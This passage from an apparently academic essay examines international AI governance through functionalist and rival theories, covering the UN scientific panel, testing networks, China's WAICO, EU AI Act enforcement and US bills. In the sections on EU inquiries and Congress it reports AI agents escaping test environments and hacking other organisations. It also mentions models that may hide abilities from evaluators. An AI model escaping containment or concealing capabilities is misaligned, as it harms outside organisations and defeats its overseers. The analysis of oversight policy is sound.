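The panel's founding resolution bars it from studying military uses of AI. Its first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

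Mitrany would have approved of keeping the panel's work away from national defence, and the restriction probably made consensus easier. But the panel devoted a long passage to Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems, which had found flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The panel pointed out that both attackers and defenders can use this ability. An army's cyber unit could use it too, but the panel can only discuss civilian uses.

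The panel comes closer to delegation than the Report or the network does. A UN office coordinates its secretariat, and the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, so no single government employs the staff. The members have also promised not to take instructions from any government.

The panel's funding is less secure, because it depends on donors who are free to stop giving. The secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, for contributions without which the panel could not have done its work.

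### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers seven domains, and the United Nations (2026) presented it as groundwork for a full report in 2027.

| Domain | One of the main findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its likely course | By one estimate, the length of software task that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months |
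| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI brings measurable benefits in health where clinics and follow-up care already exist |
| The economy | Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs has fallen relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and the environment | Keeping increasingly independent AI agents under control is an unsolved problem |
| Human rights, information and democracy | AI-generated persuasion works as well with false claims as with true ones |
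| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Models serve few of the world's 7,000 languages well; one translation into Tigrinya turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure their own effects |

Some of the findings describe the kind of shared need that Mitrany's theory starts from. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.

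The panel also called the summits, the network of safety institutes and several other international venues each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggested a permanent UN platform, open to all countries, as "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. The panel added that it "stands ready to take on new tasks" if member states set them.

The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, say they made no policy recommendations, but this offer comes close to one. It is also the clearest example so far of cultivated spillover, though governments would still have to accept it.

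A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it protects its independence. It had published no declarations of its members' interests and no breakdown of its donations. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues did not allege that anyone had captured the panel, and Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed it, so the criticism came from people who wanted the panel to succeed.

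The critics also objected that the panel played down its disagreements. The members affirmed a "broad consensus" without recording who dissented from what, although their mandate is to document disagreement too. This makes the report weaker evidence that the experts agreed. The critics were less persuasive when they said that catastrophic risk had left too little room for existing harms, because the panel wrote at length about neglected languages, children and unequal access to AI.

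### The Geneva Dialogue

Bengio and Ressa presented the findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers attended.

The organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. This counts against the expectation that an international testing agency will grow out of shared need. A UN agency built around what most governments said they needed would train officials and provide computers before it tested a frontier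 model.

The United States took part despite its vote in February, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption and growth. She also argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do and should help shape standards (Richardson 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*).

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, made an almost purely functionalist argument at a side event. She said that neutral technical processes and verification systems could help rebuild trust between countries, and called for "quick wins" on the way to an international AI agency.

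Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy specialists later that month. Several thought the panel's report had helped move the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building and into safety. Others found the Geneva talks too abstract. The specialists also noted that the panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue is currently due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

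### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He proposed starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

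The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

If governments agreed, the UN's role would expand greatly. The panel currently reviews existing research and has no laboratory or access to unreleased models. The testers who could do the work are in national institutes, many of which belong to the network that the panel had called partial.

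Guterres based his case for giving the UN this role on the danger of AI and the slowness of existing institutions, rather than on the UN having earned it through good work. The first risk he described to the Security Council was AI on the battlefield, which the panel and the Dialogue are forbidden to discuss. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

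### Extension or competition?

The panel's overlap with the Report looks at first like spillover. Bengio leads both. Hoda Heidari, who helped write the Report's interim version, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to its advisory panel, are also members of the UN panel. The UN experts cite the Report's second edition repeatedly and adopt its idea of an "evidence dilemma". They could hardly have surveyed the field in about three months without Bengio's earlier work.

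But spillover also requires the first task to create the need for the second. Guterres had appointed his advisory body before anyone commissioned the Report, and developing countries wanted a UN forum because they had little say in the existing ones. By the UN's count, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. A political demand for representation therefore explains the panel better than any gap the Report identified. Sewell found much the same in his study of the UN's development funds. The panel thus looks more like Schmitter's spill-around than spillover.

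Signs of competition are also limited. The Report's second edition dropped bias and the environment partly to leave room for the panel, but the two still overlap. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw the two reports converging on jobs, biological risks, cyberattacks and personal autonomy. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the May 2027 Dialogue, and a third edition of the Report would appear a few months earlier if it keeps to its past schedule. Ministers would then receive two long reviews of much the same research, led by the same person.

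The panel has an advantage in competing for governments' attention because its mandate guarantees it a place on the Dialogue's agenda. Summit hosts have been free to ignore the Report, as the hosts in New Delhi did. The Report's advantages are its narrower subject and tested procedures. Its writers can also discuss military risks if Bengio chooses, since no resolution forbids it. There is no public evidence that either has taken money or staff from the other, though both depend on Bengio's time.

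### China's part

China has joined most of the scientific and diplomatic work. It signed the Bletchley declaration, and the Report's interim version lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a member of its advisory panel (Privitera et al.). Two of the UN panel's members are Chinese: Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai.

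But China has never joined the testing, either under the Bletchley plan or in the network. In February 2025, Chinese organisations launched a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single government agency.

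In July 2026 one of those research bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations around the world to pool their capacity to evaluate models. Tanner and colleagues mention the initiative only briefly, but it shows that the network is not the only group offering a common approach to testing.

China's largest project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Chinese officials described it at the time as a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they said should remain the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

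Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai and meant to promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders.

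Some of the specialists quoted by Tanner and colleagues dismissed WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments, with no Western members and few African ones. They were wrong about Africa, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African founding members, more than a third of the total. Their criticism about commitments is better supported, because the organisation has broad aims and no record of work yet.

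WAICO is also a poor example of functionalism, since its members signed a treaty first and will look for tasks afterwards.

### Chinese and American reasons

Chinese officials present the main problem as unequal access. At the Geneva Dialogue, Ambassador Jia Guide said cooperation should focus on capacity-building and run mainly through the UN. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

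This matches what most governments told the Dialogue's organisers they wanted. It also suits China's interests, because a country that is free to choose may choose Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* explains that the Chinese government regards American export controls on chips and models as an attempt to preserve technological dominance.

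The Chinese position also covers safety. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) summarises a statement from the Shanghai conference in July that called for risk management and stronger safeguards for frontier models.

American officials have said more about why they oppose the UN bodies than about why they test only with partners, but their reasons for the latter are not hard to infer. They told the General Assembly that AI would determine strategic competition, and NIST lists countering authoritarian influence as one purpose of the US centre's work in the network. The centre also examines foreign models for back doors, so its staff see Chinese developers as subjects of investigation.

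Any American administration would have a practical reason to leave China out of joint testing. A joint cyber test would show Chinese officials what an American model can break into and how the testers got it to perform at its best. The Americans also give up little by leaving China out, since the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without joining any common body with China. Chinese testers cannot examine an American model's underlying abilities in the same way if its developer keeps the weights private.

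### Wide membership or deep cooperation

Political scientists have long described a trade-off between how many members an organisation has and how deeply they cooperate. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that states reach deeper agreements if a few willing states start and admit others later, because a large founding group settles for what its least willing members will accept. The AI bodies mostly fit this pattern.

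| Arrangement | Countries | United States and China | Most demanding work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American joint tests | 2 | United States only | Tests of two unreleased American models in 2024 |
| The network | 9, and the EU | United States only | Joint tests, mostly of downloadable models, and voluntary guidance |
| The Report | 29, with the UN, EU and OECD | China; the United States left before the second edition | A review of published research |
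| The UN panel | Appointed by an assembly of 193 | Experts from both; the US government opposed their appointment | A review of published research |
| WAICO | 29 founders | China only | A founding treaty |

The scientific reviews are the best evidence that technical work can bring rivals together. The UN panel has members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and they agreed on the broad content of a report within months. But this is less of an achievement than the members' nationalities suggest, since Heidari, whom the panel lists under Iran, works at an American university. The members also only had to agree on what published studies show.

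Keeping rivals out has not guaranteed deep cooperation either. The network's ten members are mostly close partners, yet they have published no joint test of an unreleased model. In September 2026 the US government asked American companies to withhold new models even from the British institute. China was not a member and could not block anything, so its absence was clearly not enough to make the others share. Governments also guard information about frontier models from their friends, so a smaller membership only reduces the problem.

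Countries have not split neatly into two camps either. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Three weeks later it became a founding member of WAICO. A government can belong to both because their demands on members have so far conflicted little. Belonging to both would become harder if either group required its members to use a particular country's models or to keep test results from outsiders.

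Downs and his co-authors would advise the network to deepen its cooperation first and invite China later. By then, however, China and its partners may have settled on other methods and may see the network's standards as American. Admitting China now would make the methods more widely acceptable, but the other members would probably share even less.

A narrower task might avoid part of this choice. The specialists in Tanner and colleagues' account doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on particular problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. Because people in both countries can already download these models, the two governments could exchange warnings about them without showing each other unreleased products.

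## From voluntary testing to legal powers in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Office belongs to the testing network and also enforces a law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand a model for testing, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its developer. The US centre still relies on voluntary agreements, but members of Congress have put forward three bills that would give a federal regulator similar powers. If the network's technical work had helped produce any of these powers, that would be the best evidence so far for functionalism.

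### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

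Enforcement begins informally. In its advice to companies, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice. If talking does not settle the matter, the office can turn to its formal powers, which a law firm's guide, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), sets out in order:

1. It can request information and documents. A company that refuses can receive a fine for that alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.
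2. It can obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can commission independent experts and give them access to source code.
3. It can require the developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk.
4. In serious cases it can have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

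The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, though losing the European market might well cost it more.

When the US government asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute in September 2026, the institute could only wait. In the same position, the EU's AI Office could demand access to any model the developer offered in the EU. But a company facing conflicting demands from the US and the EU could delay its European release.

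### Older than the network

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. Legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, as ChatGPT and similar systems spread, and agreed on the main points in December 2023, about a month after Britain set up its institute. The Commission set up the AI Office early in 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. The network first met in November 2024, so it cannot have caused the EU to create these powers.

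The Act does have an older functionalist history. Its legal basis is the EU's single market, since separate national rules would have made it harder for companies to sell AI across borders. Haas would have recognised this as functional spillover from a common market to a common law on one of the products sold in it. Twenty-seven states delegated real authority over AI developers to the Commission, more than any of the other AI bodies has received. They could do so because they already had a common legislature, an executive to enforce its laws and a court to settle disputes. Apart from France, the network's other members do not share these institutions with the EU.

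### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

The Act states developers' duties in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

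Signatories promise to have independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most capable models for severe risks. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to the American auditing organisation AVERI, cited in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

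It is hard to decide how much access is adequate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the Code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. It also finds that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. A developer might think it appropriate to let an evaluator send questions to the finished product for a week, but an evaluator checking whether the model is hiding an ability may need a version without safeguards or access to its internal workings.

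Security makes this harder, because a developer that gives outsiders deep access risks losing its most valuable property. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, argues that such rules require security and privacy in audits but give little detail on how to achieve them. MINT Research reports that Tryens favours secure enclaves, protected computing environments that are a compromise between sharing everything and sharing nothing. An enclave might eventually let institutes from several countries examine the same unreleased model without any of them keeping a copy.

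The Code's drafters could not have used the network's joint guidance, because the members finished it a year later. They could have read the first two joint exercises, but these offered little help with access because they tested models that anyone could download.

The International AI Safety Report is more closely connected to the Code, because some of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group that drafted the Code's measures on technical risk mitigation, and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the Report's interim version, was one of the vice-chairs. They brought much of the same knowledge to both texts. This overlap fits Peter Haas's account of experts who gain influence by working inside government, and it may be the Report's most important effect so far. But the Code gets its force from a law the EU had already passed.

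### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, because AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations that summer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

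Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its new powers, the office had therefore publicly used only the mildest of them in its most prominent case.

The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. Neither the AI Office nor any of its network partners had found them through an evaluation, so technical cooperation contributed little even to this first use of the powers.

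The Commission may also lack jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October because both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

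The companies can argue that legislators wanted to regulate products, not laboratory experiments, and that an accident does not turn an experiment into a product. The Commission can answer that both companies sell powerful models in Europe and have a duty to manage the risks of developing them. It can also point out that an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers is operating outside the laboratory, even if its developer did not intend it to. The second point is strong as a matter of policy, but a court might not accept that an accidental escape is the kind of real-world testing the legislators had in mind.

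The answer matters a great deal because developers often run their most dangerous experiments months before they sell anything. If the exemption covers all of this work, the AI Office will have its strongest powers over finished products. The British institute might then see more of a model's early development than the European regulator, as long as developers keep inviting it in.

### Three bills in Congress

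American testers have felt the lack of compulsory access from the beginning. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, a founder of NIST's 2023 AI safety effort recalls that it needed evaluators inside the leading companies, but its small team "had neither the funding nor the access" to do this. Functional spillover can start when testers discover that they lack the powers they need, but here the missing powers were domestic ones, those of the US government over American companies.

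*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test | Power over release |
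|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |

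The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the original in July with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), they wanted uniform national standards so that companies would not face different rules from state to state. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

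The SAFE AI Act would expand the US centre's powers the most. The centre now depends on companies' consent, but under the act its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, a stage that Europe's research exemption may protect, and again before release. The centre could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

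Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the rate the British institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete would double almost four times in those 18 months.

The sponsors explained their reasons in an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs objected that the companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts, and Maloy wanted "an outside set of eyes". None of the three mentioned the network or any foreign institute. Hashim and colleagues also do not describe a role for foreign test results in any of the three proposals.

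In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations had made a similar case in a letter to Senate leaders. They argued that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts called for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They called the companies' voluntary commitments to openness progress, but said these reached "only as far as tech companies will allow".

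Mitrany expected an agency to gain authority because people valued its work, but the American campaigners want a regulator because they think voluntary arrangements have failed to control the companies. Although the centre's competence may help explain why the SAFE AI Act's sponsors would entrust it with so much, the demand for new powers came mostly from fear and distrust.

### Access and evidence

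Companies have also offered outsiders more access without being legally required to. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers committed to "embedded" assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's superintelligence task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

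The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about such promises. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still produce nothing useful to a government. The company might show the evaluator the wrong version of a model, forbid publication of an awkward result, or allow everything to be published and then ignore it. Apollo Research would gain from a wider market for embedded evaluators, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that they may "not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

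Publication is already a point of conflict. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The month before, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no significant other business with the companies they assess, and never accept payment that depends on what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

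By the same reasoning, the American and British totals of completed tests are not very informative. They mostly measure how often developers gave testers access, not how much the testers learned or whether anyone changed a decision as a result.

A law can solve only part of this problem. The AI Office can demand access to a model and order the developer to act on the test results. But it still has to run a good test and persuade a court that the results justified the order, and legislation cannot provide an agreed method for testing frontier models.

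### Promises in Paris

The network received some recognition in November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, at an international meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also named Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

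In the Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories started from the premise, very close to Mitrany's, that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. They also recognised that the network could help make evaluation methods and results more comparable between countries. The governments that met in New Delhi nine months earlier had not mentioned the network.

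The Call's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that might hold testing tools and results. These two promises could give the network useful work. Its members have yet to agree on a standard report form. Canada, France, Japan and Britain belong to the network and signed the Call, so they could start using a common form without waiting for the other six members.

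The promises on testing are much weaker. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in keeping with existing practices and arrangements. A company could therefore refuse an evaluator and still claim to have kept its word. The signatories left safety standards to national authorities and said only that they would explore whether a common mechanism for handling incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked effective enforcement.

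Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed both the Paris Call and the EU's Code of Practice. Under the Call, they can decide whether an outside test is appropriate, but the Commission can overrule them under the AI Act if they sell a model in Europe. Nothing agreed in Paris would extend that power to other countries.

### What the network could still contribute

Neither the European powers nor the American proposals came from the network. Its best remaining opportunity is to influence how regulators use powers they got from other sources.

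The AI Office has to decide what counts as a competent evaluation and adequate access. It can draw on some shared experience, since its staff helped run the cyber tests in the network's third joint exercise. If it judged developers' tests by the network's guidance, that voluntary guidance would have legal consequences in the EU. The common method would gain authority, although the current guidance covers only automated tests.

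The regulator may find it harder to share its test results than its methods. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries with which it has confidentiality arrangements. Most of the network's other members are not regulators, so the EU might have to negotiate separate arrangements before sharing results from compulsory tests with them.

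American officials may also become more cautious. The US centre supplied much of the network's guidance, but it has to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. Once the AI Office can cite that guidance in a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, the centre's staff will have to consider whether each technical improvement could help a foreign regulator fine an American company.

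## Other explanations of the record

If American officials start holding back improvements to the guidance for fear of European fines, Mitrany's theory will do little to explain it. Four other accounts of cooperation between states might explain it better, and each fits part of what has happened since 2023. Their supporters would also expect officials to meet and write down common methods, so those early steps don't distinguish these accounts from functionalism. The table lists facts that could distinguish them.

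| Account | What its supporters expect | Fact that would favour it over functionalism |
|---|---|---|
| Transgovernmental networks | Officials share methods indefinitely and keep all authority at home | Common methods spread for years, but members give the network no staff, money or decisions |
| Realism | States cooperate while it serves them and take testing back once it matters for security | A government cuts off its partners although nobody doubts the quality of their work |
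| Postfunctionalism | Technical integration stops when parties and voters start fighting over it | Cooperation stalls after a public campaign against it |
| Shocks | Authority grows in jumps after alarming events | New powers follow an accident or a frightening model, with no completed technical task behind them |

### Networks of officials

The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter thought the state was separating into its working parts, such as courts, regulators and ministries, which increasingly dealt directly with their counterparts abroad. One of her leading examples in *The Real New World Order* (1997) was the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision. Twelve central bank governors created it by a simple agreement among themselves, and in 1988 they adopted minimum capital requirements for banks. Their decisions were not binding, but the members carried them out at home and often cited the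 committee when they argued for domestic action.

Slaughter wrote that such networks "do not aspire to exercise power" independently of their members. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, explained how they can still have large effects. Inside the network, officials have only soft power, meaning information and persuasion, but those who are persuaded go home and use the hard power that their own law gives them. By this standard, the AI network could succeed completely without gaining a budget or a vote.

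Slaughter drew on Kal Raustiala's study of securities, competition and environmental regulators, which found that rules tend to spread through networks from stronger regulators to weaker ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission trains hundreds of foreign officials and signs agreements with their agencies. If a foreign agency lacks the powers to follow American practice, the commission generally asks it to seek new legislation. The network's guidance of July 2026, which follows an American draft, looks like a mild case of the same pattern.

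Slaughter also noted that the United States had favoured networks in competition policy because it disagreed with important trading partners and had much to lose in treaty negotiations. That would explain why American officials voted against the UN panel's members but kept their seat in the testing network.

So far the record favours Slaughter over Mitrany, since the members have agreed on methods but transferred no authority. The AI network is weaker than the Basle one, however. Central bankers could order banks in their own countries to hold more capital, and they did. Outside the EU, officials from the AI institutes have little power of this kind at home.

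The two theories are also hard to separate. Raustiala argued that when countries' rules converge, deeper cooperation through formal agreements often becomes possible. A network could therefore be an early stage of Mitrany's sequence, but only its later history would show whether cooperation went further.

### Realism and the taking back of access

Slaughter doubted that networks would help much against a serious military threat. Realists start from such threats, and hold that states care most about their own security and power. The best-known realist attack on international institutions is John Mearsheimer's article "The False Promise of International Institutions" (winter 1994–95), which concluded that institutions "have minimal influence on state behavior" (quoted in Keohane and Martin 1995). A realist would expect governments to share AI tests as long as the results have no great military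 value, and to stop when they do.

The US government came close to this in June 2026. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that on 12 June the government barred every foreign national from Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so it suspended access for all of them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Fable 5 had been on the market for three days.

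The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described frontier models as new instruments of American influence, which allies could no longer expect to receive on the basis of shared values alone. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) concluded that, in domestic testing, companies submit to the "voluntary" review before release under the threat of immediate export controls. The same threat affects foreign testers, because a developer may need its government's tolerance to show them a model. The September request to keep new models from the British institute did not require a formal order.

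Realists can explain these interruptions better than functionalists can, since nobody had complained about the testers' work. They have more trouble explaining why the June controls lasted only 18 days and the September interruption only 17, and why the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without their cyber safeguards by December. A government determined to keep dangerous knowledge to itself would be unlikely to have allowed those tests.

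A realist could plausibly answer that Britain is a close intelligence partner, that Americans also learn from British tests, and that Washington can end the arrangement whenever it likes. But if realists count both withdrawal and sharing as evidence that security comes first, no event could count against their theory. Keohane and Martin made much the same complaint about Mearsheimer. He had forecast the decline of NATO and the European Community after the Cold War, and when both expanded instead, he fell back on a more general claim that was harder to refute. In AI, strong evidence against realism would be a government accepting a real security cost to keep a common testing arrangement going, but none has done so yet.

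Realism is also a rather poor explanation of the American refusal to back the International AI Safety Report, because reviewing published research gave up no advantage to other states. Ruggie (1995) recounts in *The False Premise of Realism* that Franklin Roosevelt first wanted a regional postwar security order run by four great powers, but came to believe that only a worldwide plan would appeal to the American public. Domestic opinion changed the design of an institution that realists would explain by power alone, and it might also stop a government from joining one.

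Liberal intergovernmentalism, a related school, emphasises bargaining between states rather than the fear that realists emphasise. *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) summarises its expectation that the states that need an agreement least can set its terms, and that governments delegate only as much as they must to make the others comply. The United States has its own testers and most of the leading developers, so it needs the network less than any other member does, and the network's terms are accordingly modest.

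### Voters, parties and national identity

Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) that people judge where authority should lie by efficiency, by who gains and loses, and by identity. Efficiency and material gain matter most while officials and interest groups handle an issue quietly. Once the issue reaches elections and referendums, politicians can appeal to national identity, and a solution that would work well in theory may become impossible to adopt.

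Early neofunctionalists expected European integration to become more controversial, but they thought controversy would help it along. Hooghe and Marks (2005), in *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right*, found instead that voters who had tolerated integration now constrained it. Integration had led to 28 national referendums in 17 member and candidate countries, while public support had failed to rise and in some countries had fallen.

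Some of what Hooghe and Marks wrote about Europe applies easily here. They pointed out in 2009 that states can write a quite precise agreement on oil tanker safety, whereas a regime with broad authority is open-ended and leaves room for later argument. Guidance on scoring a benchmark is closer to the tanker agreement. In the euro crisis, governments afraid of nationalist opposition avoided a fiscal union and gave much of the work to unelected regulators, treating it as a technical matter. The network's members may have done something similar when they replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name.

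AI became a public issue in the United States in 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a newsletter from an American research and advocacy group, 63% of Americans in a survey published in June thought the technology was advancing too quickly. On 18 July people held 142 protests in 42 states against data centres.

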